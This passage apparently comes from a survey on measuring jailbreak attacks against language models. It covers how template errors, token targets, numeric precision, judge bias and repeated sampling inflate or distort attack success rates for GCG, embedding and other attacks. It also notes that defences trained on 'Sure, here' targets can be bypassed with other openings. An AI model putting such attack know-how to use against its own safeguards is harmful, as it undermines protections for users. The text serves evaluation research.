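A researcher could reasonably have chosen any of these set-ups. The five with a system prompt range from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt lowers the rate to 47%.

Not every row is evidence of a real effect. With 100 requests, the standard error on each rate is about 4 or 5 points, so the 6-point drop from 77% to 71% with int8 could be chance. Beyer and colleagues describe the int8 result as 14% lower, but they compare it with the Hugging Face row, which also has a different template. They write that the Hugging Face run used the standard GCG filter, but their table lists the strict one, so the 85% may reflect two changes instead of one. Allowing non-ASCII characters gives the attack more suffixes to choose from,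 which couldn't make a perfect search do worse, so the 4-point drop in that row must come from chance or from a less effective search.

The 30-point drop without a system prompt is far too large to be due to chance, and it matters most when comparing model families. Beyer's group ran Llama 2 without a system prompt because that is the recommended set-up for that model. A study that removed system prompts from every model for consistency would test Llama 2 as recommended but Llama 3.1 in an unusual set-up, which would make Llama 3.1 look much more robust than it does in normal use.

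Smaller discrepancies are common even when researchers try to match the original settings. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. The new success rates ranged from 16 points below the published ones to 20 points above, with an average absolute gap of 5.7 points. The mean difference was only 0.26 points because gaps in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. That figure makes the agreement look slightly better than it was, since only attacks that fell more than 10 points short got an extra round of repairs. Most of the tests used GPT models, so they reveal little about gradient attacks, but they give a rough idea of how far two honest implementations can differ.

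### The missing space

Llama 2 begins every reply with a space token, as Lin and colleagues also noticed. The tokenizer doesn't add this space to the target string, even with the correct template, so the researcher has to insert it by hand. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 with and without the space. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of requests with the space and 63% without it.

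The loss explains why a single missing token matters so much. Suppose that, partway through an attack, the model gives the space a 99.9% chance of coming first and "Sure" a 20% chance of coming next. If the target includes the space, these two tokens add

$$-\log 0.999 - \log 0.2 \approx 1.6$$

to the loss. If the target leaves it out, "Sure" has to come first. All tokens other than the space share the remaining 0.1%, and if "Sure" gets a tenth of that, it adds

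$$-\log 0.0001 \approx 9.2$$

The model is equally close to complying in both cases, but the faulty target makes it look much further away. The optimiser then uses its steps to move probability from the space to "Sure", which is unrelated to overcoming a refusal. According to Beyer's group, probability is much harder to move away from whitespace than from ordinary text. In their experiment, the correct version quickly reached a loss less than half that of the faulty one.

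The error is also hard to notice because software often strips whitespace when it turns tokens back into text, so the printed replies look normal. Beyer's group recommend comparing the target with the model's own replies token by token.

This error affects only models that normally begin a response with a token the target lacks. If a study made it on every model, Llama 2 would lose 28 points and a model that starts directly with a word would lose none. The 2024 preprint found a 25-point gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna in first-response success. That gap came from an embedding attack, so it may have a different cause, but this kind of error could create a gap of similar size.

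*AdversariaLLM* reports a gain of up to 28% from similar fixes, but this isn't independent confirmation because some of the same researchers worked on both papers.

### Which errors affect embedding attacks

Beyer and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with an embedding attack, so we have to look at how the attack works to infer which errors carry over.

Template errors should affect embedding attacks too. The optimised vectors sit inside the template, and both the gradient and the reply depend on everything around them, so a perturbation found with one template may fail with another. Even with the same template, the prompt can change from one day to the next, because some templates insert the current date automatically. An attacker could therefore optimise the vectors on one prompt and test them on a slightly different one.

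A misplaced target should also cause problems for the embedding attack, because it minimises the same cross-entropy loss as GCG, though the effect on the final success rate may be smaller. An unrestricted attack that can drive the loss to zero, as in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, can probably overcome a misplaced token given enough steps, but the weaker attacks that evaluators need to tell models apart may not be able to.

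As in GCG, precision matters because rounding the weights changes the model's outputs and gradients. Precision can also affect the attack vectors. BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, and those between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. If the code stores the vectors in BF16, adding 0.001 to a number in either range leaves it unchanged.

In BF16, the 2024 attack's step of 0.001 can change Llama's embeddings, which are much smaller than Gemma's. On Gemma 2 9B, with the standard deviation of 1.4 estimated earlier, about 70% of the numbers would be above 0.5 in absolute value, too large for the step to change them. Storing the vectors in a 32-bit format avoids the problem. Two implementations with identical published settings, one using BF16 and the other 32-bit, could therefore give similar results on Llama and very different ones on Gemma.

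Token filtering doesn't apply to embedding attacks unless the attacker projects the vectors into tokens, because the vectors themselves don't have to be entered as text.

### Target strings that suit some models better than others

Even a correctly placed target string can suit one model better than another. Nearly all of HarmBench's targets begin with "Sure, here", and most of the strongest attacks use the dataset's targets. A model that normally begins helpful answers differently is harder to push towards this opening, so it can look more robust even if harmful answers are just as easy to elicit from it.

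Beyer and colleagues tested whether the same target opening suits all models equally, using a harmless request for a blog post about a programming library. They measured each model's loss on an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post", where a higher loss means the model assigned the answer a lower probability. The losses varied widely, which suggests that the opening suited some models better than others. Refusal can't explain the variation, because the request was harmless.

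Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) report in *AdvPrefix* that Llama 3 rarely begins its responses with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". When they changed the opening of the target string from "Sure, here" to "Here" and reran GCG on the model, the attack reached lower losses and succeeded more often. The rest of the target stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the opening biases the results.

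In their main experiment, Zhu's group chose a new target for each model and request, looking for an opening that the model was fairly likely to produce and likely to follow with a full harmful answer. The table compares these targets with the standard ones, using GCG with a 20-token suffix on 50 AdvBench requests. Incomplete replies end before giving an answer, and unfaithful ones go off topic or give vague, unrealistic or sarcastic content. Figures are percentages, with the standard target's result on the left of each arrow.

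| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 → 24.0 | 72.3 → 70.0 | 0 → 0 | 14.6 → 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 → 54.6 | 45.6 → 23.7 | 22.1 → 4.1 | 19.5 → 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 45.0 | 48.3 → 18.0 | 16.8 → 4.0 | 18.1 → 33.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 → 42.0 | 4.0 → 17.0 | 17.0 → 6.0 | 67.8 → 35.0 |

With the standard targets, all four models look about equally robust. With targets chosen for each model, the attack success rate ranges from 24.0% on Llama 2 to 54.6% on Llama 3. Fixed targets can therefore hide real differences between models as well as create false ones.

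In another version of the experiment, GCG optimised the whole prompt instead of only a suffix. With the standard targets, it succeeded on 42.1% of requests for Llama 2 and 14.1% for Llama 3, so Llama 3 looked much safer. With the chosen targets, the rates rose to 72.6% for Llama 2 and 79.5% for Llama 3, so Llama 3 was slightly easier to attack.

Openings that are easier to reach explain only part of the improvement. Zhu's group treat a direct refusal as a sign that the optimiser failed to reach the target. On Llama 3, direct refusals fell by 22 points and incomplete answers by 18, so each accounts for roughly half of the improvement. On Gemma 2, direct refusals rose by 13 points, but the attack still did better because the model gave a usable answer more often once it had begun. In the earlier terms, the new targets raised both $r$ and $h$ on Llama 3, but only $h$ on Gemma 2.

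The same judge helped choose the targets and then scored the results, which could bias the comparison. Zhu and colleagues report that the improvement held with three other judges.

For embedding attacks, the effect on $h$ probably matters more, because a strong attack can usually force the target to appear. Zhu's group tested a similar case by writing the standard opening into the model's reply. Direct refusals disappeared, but incomplete and unfaithful answers remained frequent, and success was not much higher than with GCG. An embedding attack that reaches its target on every request could still often produce such answers.

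*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed targets with a search that adapts to the model's own replies, using GCG and PGD on 200 HarmBench requests. PGD is a gradient attack that works on weighted mixtures of tokens before converting them into text. The left-hand figure in each cell is for the fixed target.

| Model | GCG (%) | PGD (%) |
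|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 → 88 | 56 → 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 → 87 | 54 → 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 → 56 | 17 → 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 → 73 | 57 → 69 |
| Vicuna 7B | 86 → 95 | 87 → 94 |

The gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3 was 3 points under GCG with the fixed target and 17 points with the adaptive search. The gap between Vicuna and the larger Gemma model shrank from 23 points to 8, but much of that change is a ceiling effect. On the logistic scale used earlier, this gap fell only from about 1.3 to 1.0, so Gemma kept most of its advantage.

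The same judge guided GCG's adaptive search and scored the final replies, so the attack may have exploited the judge's mistakes. A different judge guided the PGD search, and the improvement on Gemma was similar, which suggests that it was mostly real.

### Defences trained on the attacker's target

A more serious bias arises when developers train a defence on the same kind of target string that evaluators later use in the attack. The model may learn to avoid one opening phrase without becoming much better at withholding harmful answers.

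In the blog-post test, Beyer and colleagues found extremely high losses on "Sure, here" for several models with added safety training, including some defended with circuit breakers and others with CAT, which trains on bounded embedding attacks. They think the training data probably contained similar openings. CAT's objective makes this plausible because one of its terms lowers the probability of harmful answers. If those answers begin with "Sure, here", the model can lower their probability by making that opening unlikely, whatever comes after it.

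Results for Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers fit this explanation. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the standard targets, close to the 2.5% in the original evaluation. With targets chosen by Zhu's method, Geisler and colleagues measured 14%. The adaptive search reached 23% when it started from the standard targets and 50% when it started from harmful replies that earlier attacks had obtained from the undefended model, though the 50% covers only the requests on which those attacks had worked. Most of the defence's apparent strength against standard GCG may still be real, since 14% is well below the undefended model's 35%. But an evaluator who used only the standard targets would have missed most of the successes found with the other targets.

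The same kind of leak may explain why R2D2, the defence trained against GCG, resisted GCG much better than it resisted PAIR in HarmBench. Beyer and colleagues point out that R2D2 also resists AutoDAN fairly well, although AutoDAN searches quite differently from GCG. GCG and AutoDAN both use the dataset's target strings, while PAIR relies on them much less.

Using different requests and different targets for training and testing would reduce the leak. Changing only the requests wouldn't be enough if every target still began with "Sure, here".

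### What AdversariaLLM standardises

The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox, released in November 2025, tries to prevent many of these errors by running different attacks through the same code. The *AdversariaLLM* paper reports that some model files on Hugging Face came with non-standard templates, wrong end-of-turn tokens or incorrect length limits. The toolbox corrects these for the models it supports and makes users choose the numerical precision.

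The toolbox evaluates the attack at every step by default, so a single run can give both last-step and cumulative success and show how quickly the attack worked. It can also sample several replies at each step. It saves the exact tokens or embedding vectors the model received, so another researcher can check whether a date in the template or a missing space affected the result.

The toolbox measures the attack budget in forward passes through the model, elapsed time and arithmetic operations. It records the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample replies. With its original settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes to find a suffix but samples only one final reply. PAIR needs up to 60 replies from the target model and another 60 from the model that writes the prompts. At 500 tokens per reply, that is about 60,000 passes. PAIR uses less computation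 by this count, but it has many more chances to get a harmful reply.

Another correction concerns batching, which researchers often use to save time by having a model answer several prompts of different lengths at once. The replies should match those it gives to each prompt separately, apart from small rounding effects, but with the standard code they often don't. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard code matched the reference output 19% of the time, and the toolbox matched it 71% of the time.

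An appendix gives the average number of tokens before the two outputs diverged:

| Model | Standard code | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |

On R2D2, the standard code usually produced replies that differed from the first token onward, so a batched test of that defence could have judged replies that the model wouldn't have given to the same prompts one at a time. The new code did slightly worse than the standard code on Phi-3-mini. The paper's headline figure is a 2.12-fold improvement, but its averages give about 2.5. If 71% of Llama 3.1's outputs had matched for a full 256 tokens, the average in the table would be at least 182. It is lower, so either many replies were much shorter than 256 tokens or the two figures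 come from different tests.

The developers also acknowledge that results can still vary with hardware, batch size and changing template text. They note that the toolbox focuses on open-weight models and doesn't directly support defences added around a model, such as software that alters prompts before they reach it. Its standards will matter only if researchers adopt it, and Beyer and colleagues report that many still build their own code because they find shared frameworks inflexible, unreliable or too complicated.

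The toolbox also leaves the embedding attack's optimisation method and distance limit to the user, so studies that share its code may still run attacks of different strengths.

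## How judges and repeated attempts change the result

Two groups can get identical responses from a model but publish different success rates if their judges disagree about which responses are harmful. When an attack gets several attempts per request, the judge also has several chances to make a mistake. Either problem can change which attack or model looks strongest.

### Two judges and five million responses

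Beyer and colleagues measured how closely two common judges agree. They ran 10 attacks on 25 models, using the 300 HarmBench requests that don't ask for copyrighted text, and graded all 5,269,564 responses with both judges. The judges were HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, and StrongREJECT's, a fine-tuned Gemma with 2 billion, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

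StrongREJECT's judge defines a jailbreak more strictly than the other judge and, as expected, gave lower success rates. The two judges' rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The gap varied, so readers can't correct for it with a single adjustment. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so models with the same base can still need separate checks.

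The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Beyer and colleagues argue that when two judges disagree, at least one must also disagree with people. That follows only if both judges use the same definition of success. StrongREJECT's is stricter, so some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a jailbreak.

In a smaller case with human labels, OpenAI researchers compared their o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts in 2024. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart that the automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of prompts and Claude on 78.9%, a significant difference ($p \approx 0.004$). Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, which do not differ significantly ($p \approx 0.38$). The judge underrated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by 4.5.

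### Why uneven errors are worse than constant ones

The earlier formula for the measured success rate can be rearranged as

$$\text{ASR} = f + (s-f)\,T$$

where $T$ is the true share of harmful answers, and $s$ and $f$ are the fractions of harmful and harmless answers that the judge flags. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two models, $f$ cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

$$\text{ASR}_1 - \text{ASR}_2 = (s-f)(T_1 - T_2)$$

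The judge shrinks the measured gap between the models but keeps them in the right order, as long as it flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. If its error rates differ between models, the order can be wrong. In this invented example, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both models.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 40% |
| Measured, with $f$ = 10% for both | 34% | 42% |
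| Measured, with $f$ = 25% for C and 5% for D | 44.5% | 39% |

In the last row, the safer model looks more vulnerable. Testing more requests wouldn't help, because the error doesn't average out.

Defences that change how a model writes can make a judge's error rate differ between models. Beyer and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues' finding that judges wrongly flag responses as harmful more often when they come from models with circuit breakers than from ordinary models. Such errors would make the defence look less effective than it is.

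### What human reviewers found

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest human check among these studies, with 6,642 human labels. Schwinn worked on both this study and Beyer's. The researchers attacked four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were repeated plain requests, GCG, the adaptive version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 versions of a request with random character changes.

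The reviewers rated each response from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to help, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the rest. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them.

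They then compared four automated judges with the human labels on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the cut-off score didn't make the judges reliable. JailJudge, for example, scored a random harmful response from Llama above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

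The four judges would be much more accurate across all responses than these figures suggest. The reviewers saw only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted their time. The four judges therefore faced mostly hard cases, including many harmless responses that StrongREJECT's judge had wrongly flagged. Because the reviewers saw only flagged responses, the audit also can't show how many harmful ones that judge missed.

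It does show how often a flagged response was a real success. By the audit's counts, reviewers found 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the labelled responses were genuine. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, and describes the sample as relatively balanced.)

The audit concludes that judge error produced some of the gains reported for new attacks. In its main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were genuine successes.

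That correction is reasonable when each successful request has only one flagged response, but it lowers the score too much when there are several, because only one has to be genuine. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, five independent ones have a 71% chance of including at least one. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. Best-of-N's high score was therefore unreliable, but its corrected score may be too low.

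### One attack at 96.0% or 2.7%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. It used three judges: a list of refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 following StrongREJECT's written instructions. The table gives the average success rate across the three models, in percent, for five of the attacks.

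| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight when success is judged by refusal phrases and last when it is judged by Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response neither refuses nor helps, so the phrase list wrongly counts it as a success.

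The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier is stricter than the Qwen3 judge on DeepInception and far more lenient on translation, so no single adjustment would make their results agree. Nobody checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and it was also used to help construct the PAIR and persuasive rewording attacks.

The ranking of the models depended less on the judge. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest to attack and Llama 2 the hardest by all three judges. But the size of the gaps between models still varied widely. GCG's success rate was 56 points higher on Vicuna than on Llama 2 by refusal phrases, but 16 points higher by the Qwen3 judge. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had nearly equal success rates by refusal phrases, with 98% on Vicuna and 100% on Qwen3 8B, but by the Qwen3 judge it had 64% on Vicuna and 4% on Qwen3 8B.

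### When the number of attempts reverses a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many attempts two of the attacks got on Vicuna, and scored the results with the Qwen3 judge.

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Both gaps exceed three standard errors if we treat the 50 requests as a random sample, so the choice of requests probably doesn't explain them. But the researchers ran each set-up only once and claim no statistical significance. The revision also removed four of rewriting's five starting points, so we can't attribute its fall to fewer responses alone.

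More attempts can also widen the gap between models, even without an attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plain harmful requests to several models and counted a request as successful if HarmBench's judge flagged any response. Going from 5 to 80 attempts raised the rate from 58% to 98% on Vicuna but only from 4% to 9% on Llama 2, so the gap grew from 54 percentage points to 89.

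### The arithmetic of false successes

Suppose that every response to a request is harmless, and that the judge wrongly flags each one independently with probability $f$. The earlier formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance of at least one false success among $N$ responses:

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

| False-positive rate $f$ | 1 response | 20 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
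| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |

The middle column applies to the cumulative measure in the 2024 embedding study, because Schwinn and colleagues sampled 20 responses per request. With $f$ at 2%, an attack that truly succeeded on 40% of requests would appear to succeed on about 60%, because a third of the failures would be counted as successes. The last step of the circuit-breaker re-test could overstate success in the same way.

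Repetition also magnifies differences between models. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's responses and 5% of another's, these errors create a gap of at most 4 points with one response per request. With 20 independent responses per request, they could create a gap of 46 points, even if neither model ever gave a harmful answer.

However, successive responses in an attack aren't independent. The vectors at step 80 are only ten small steps from those at step 70, and the request and target string haven't changed, so the two responses will often be similar. If the judge wrongly flags one, it will probably flag the other too, so the errors affect fewer requests than they would if the responses were independent. If all 20 responses were identical, the chance of a false success would be 2%, the same as for one response.

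Differences between requests have a similar effect. Suppose that 10% of requests produce responses that fool the judge 20% of the time, and the rest never do. The average error rate is still 2%, but only about 10% of requests would have a false success among 20 responses. For an average error rate of 2%, the 33% figure is therefore probably too high. (It isn't a strict maximum. If errors somehow avoided falling on the same request, the figure could reach 40%.)

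The simple formula also applies to real successes, but published results for repeated attempts can fall well below what it predicts. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response. If every request had the same chance of success, five responses would raise that to 85%, but the measured rate was 66%. On Llama 2, a success rate of 4% after 5 attempts would rise to 48% after 80 under the same assumption, but Luo and Han measured 9%. Llama 2 seems to have refused most of their requests almost every time.

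That last result also limits how often the judge could have mistaken a refusal for a success. If the judge had independently made that mistake on 2% of Llama 2's refusals, about 80% of requests would have counted as successes after 80 attempts, so its error rate on plain refusals must have been far lower. The right value of $f$ depends on the kind of response, because an embedding attack often forces an affirmative opening, and the repetition or drift that can follow is harder to judge than a refusal.

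Nguyen and colleagues measured the combined effect on Llama 2 by asking each of their 50 unchanged requests 100 times. With one response per request, all three judges gave a no-attack rate of 0%. With 100 responses, the rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and found real successes on about 42% of requests. Repetition therefore uncovered some real harmful behaviour, but more than half of the phrase list's successes were false. If the list wrongly counted just 5% of harmless responses as successes, that would be enough to produce this many false successes over 100 attempts per request.

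Repetition has the opposite effect on successes that the judge misses. If the judge overlooks one harmful response, it may catch the next, so cumulative counting tends to raise the measured rate. The exception is when the judge makes the same error every time. This may have happened with the 12 requests that were never counted as successes on Mistral in the 2024 study, if the responses kept repeating words from the request that matched the refusal list.

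### Are automated judges good enough?

Beyer and colleagues themselves give the strongest reply to these criticisms. Language is ambiguous, no rule will cover every case, and automated judges are the only practical way to grade this many responses. Reading their 5.27 million responses at one minute each would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. Judges are also improving as researchers define success more precisely.

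*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that judges are improving. Its judge splits a response into pieces, extracts those relevant to the original request, and decides whether they form a complete answer. It was right on 97.27% of 330 human-labelled responses, while eight existing methods ranged from 29% to 81%.

The older methods did even worse than those figures suggest. Even after Huang and colleagues removed explicit refusals, people counted only 73 of the 330 responses as successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 78%. GPT-4o mini, following StrongREJECT's instructions, scored 81% but missed about three quarters of the successes. In the audit, StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged far too many responses. The two tests used different models and different definitions of success, so it is hard to tell from a judge's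 name alone which way it errs.

JailMeter's test has limits too. All 330 responses came from GPT-4o mini, so the test can't show whether JailMeter's accuracy holds across models, as it must for a comparison between them. The human labels also followed the definition JailMeter was built to apply, which puts judges with other definitions at a disadvantage.

Even this much better judge is unreliable for cumulative counting. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 257 failed attacks (1.9%) as successes. At that rate, about a third of failed requests would get at least one false success over 20 independent responses. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 54 of the 257 (21%) on the same responses.

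Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that fooled the other three. The paper proposes restricting tests to 41 requests that are easier to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. But the researchers chose those requests because the judges were accurate on them, so some of the gain comes from the selection, and a benchmark of easily recognised harms could miss subtler ones.

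Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces an attack or defence check about 100 responses by hand. That would easily expose judging errors as large as those described here. If only 22% of flagged responses are genuine successes, a sample of 100 flagged responses would contain about 78 false ones.

A check of that size can't rule out a small error rate, though. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them. Even if the judge makes none, its true error rate could plausibly be 3%. At that rate, if each request gets 20 independent responses, the judge would report a false success on 46% of the requests where every response was harmless. The check also has to cover each model in the comparison. With five models, 100 responses provide only 20 per model, and the standard error for each can be as high as 11 percentage points.

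Hand-checking is most useful when reviewers read the responses flagged as successes. A study with 100 requests per model has at most 100 successes per model to confirm, however many responses the attack sampled. If a flagged response is harmless, reviewers need to read the others flagged for that request before counting the request as a failure.

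## What a fair comparison across models requires

Two success rates may measure different things even when hand-checking has confirmed that every counted success is genuine. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a gap between two rates is good evidence that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, than another.

Chouldechova's group begins with an example from medicine. In a trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these percentages to estimate the chance of survival for future patients in a wider population. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part. The group argues that jailbreak studies often make comparisons of this kind.

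### The quantity behind the percentage

Statisticians call the quantity a study wants to know the estimand, and the number it calculates from data the estimate. An ASR is an estimate. The estimand behind it is the probability that an attack achieves its goal, and Chouldechova and colleagues define it with a threat model, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$:

- $s$ is the true criterion for success. $s(R; P)$ is 1 if response $R$ to request $P$ is harmful in the intended sense, and 0 otherwise. A judge only approximates it.
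- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests that the study wants to draw conclusions about. The test requests are supposed to represent it.
- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine several attempts at one request. With a single response, the estimand is

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R; P) = 1\right]$$

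If one success among $K$ responses is enough, it becomes

$$\alpha_K = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k=1,\dots,K} s(R_k; P) = 1\right]$$

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that a difference between the quantities they are meant to estimate would support the claim being made. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

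Test requests that are not clearly harmful can make a comparison invalid, because a model that answers them is not necessarily unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not violate any reasonable reading of the usage policies the requests were meant to test. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

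Judges are the other main threat to validity, even when their overall accuracy is the same on both systems being compared. In one of the paper's examples, a judge is right 80% of the time on each system, and the true success rate is 50% on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system.

The framework covers prompt-based attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues say that attacks using a model's weights need a different setup, which they don't develop. Still, the two conditions can be applied to embedding attacks if $\mathcal{C}$ also specifies the number of vectors, the step size, the number of steps and where the vectors enter the model.

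### An unequal contest between two jailbreaks

The paper's main example is Generation Exploitation, which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, a separate group from JailMeter's, introduced in 2023. The method leaves the request unchanged and samples many responses under different generation settings. On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Huang's group reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

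GCG got one response per request, from the suffix it had reached after 500 steps. Generation Exploitation got eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. In the notation above, the comparison is roughly between $\alpha_1$ for GCG and $\alpha_{392}$ for Generation Exploitation. If a request has just a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

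$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

The 58-point gap is therefore poor evidence that either method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 tries, using suffixes from 392 of its 500 steps.

They then tested whether the generation settings themselves mattered by sampling 49 responses per request under each setting. On the same Llama 2 model, the average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model chooses tokens most randomly. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

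Both results can hold because the average doesn't show how success is spread over requests. Suppose 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The attack then succeeds on 20% of requests, whether we sample one response per request or 49. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, one response per request still gives 20% on average, but with 49 independent responses, nearly 100% of requests succeed at least once. Higher temperatures moved the model toward this second case by giving more requests a small chance of success.

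Sampling the plain request repeatedly is also a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 plain requests from Chu's comparison to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% doesn't show that Llama 2 is unsafe. But a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to succeed more often than the plain request does with the same number.

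### An average over four models

Averaging success rates over models can lead to a bad conclusion, even when each model's rate is well defined. The table shows an example from the 2024 embedding study by Schwinn and colleagues. It repeats two rows of the study's results with 20 vectors, in percent, and adds the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Individual attack, first-response | Universal attack, last-step | Difference |
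|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.5 | 95.6 | +27.1 |
| LlamaGuard | 95.8 | 97.1 | +1.3 |
| Mistral | 98.1 | 97.7 | −0.4 |
| Vicuna | 93.3 | 71.2 | −22.1 |
| Mean | 88.9 | 90.4 | +1.5 |

The two attacks are roughly equally strong on LlamaGuard and Mistral, but their overall means are close because a gain of 27.1 points on Llama 2 nearly cancels a loss of 22.1 on Vicuna. The mean difference is −7.1 points without Llama 2 and +9.3 without Vicuna.

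(The two columns also use different measures of success, so the calculation here illustrates variation between models and can't rank the two attacks.)

Suppose we want to know the average difference over a large population of models and treat these four as a random sample from it. The usual 95% interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ is the number of models and $t$ is a multiplier that grows when $n$ is small. Here $s_d$ is 20.1 points, $n$ is 4 and $t$ is 3.18, so the interval is $1.5 \pm 32.0$, or from about −31 to +34 points. For the difference on one new model from the same population, the corresponding range would run from about −70 to +73.

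The choice of requests adds much less error than the choice of models. Llama 2's 68.5% comes from 520 requests, which gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. If we care only about these four models, and the errors in the eight rates are independent, the margin on the mean difference is about 1.7 points, compared with 32 points if we want to generalize to other models.

For the more general question, testing more models would reduce the margin far more than sending more requests. Nearly all the variation is between models, so even an unlimited number of requests would shrink the margin only from 32.0 to about 31.9 points. If the standard deviation stayed at 20 points, a margin of 10 points would take about 19 models and a margin of 5 points about 65. These numbers are rough because four models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

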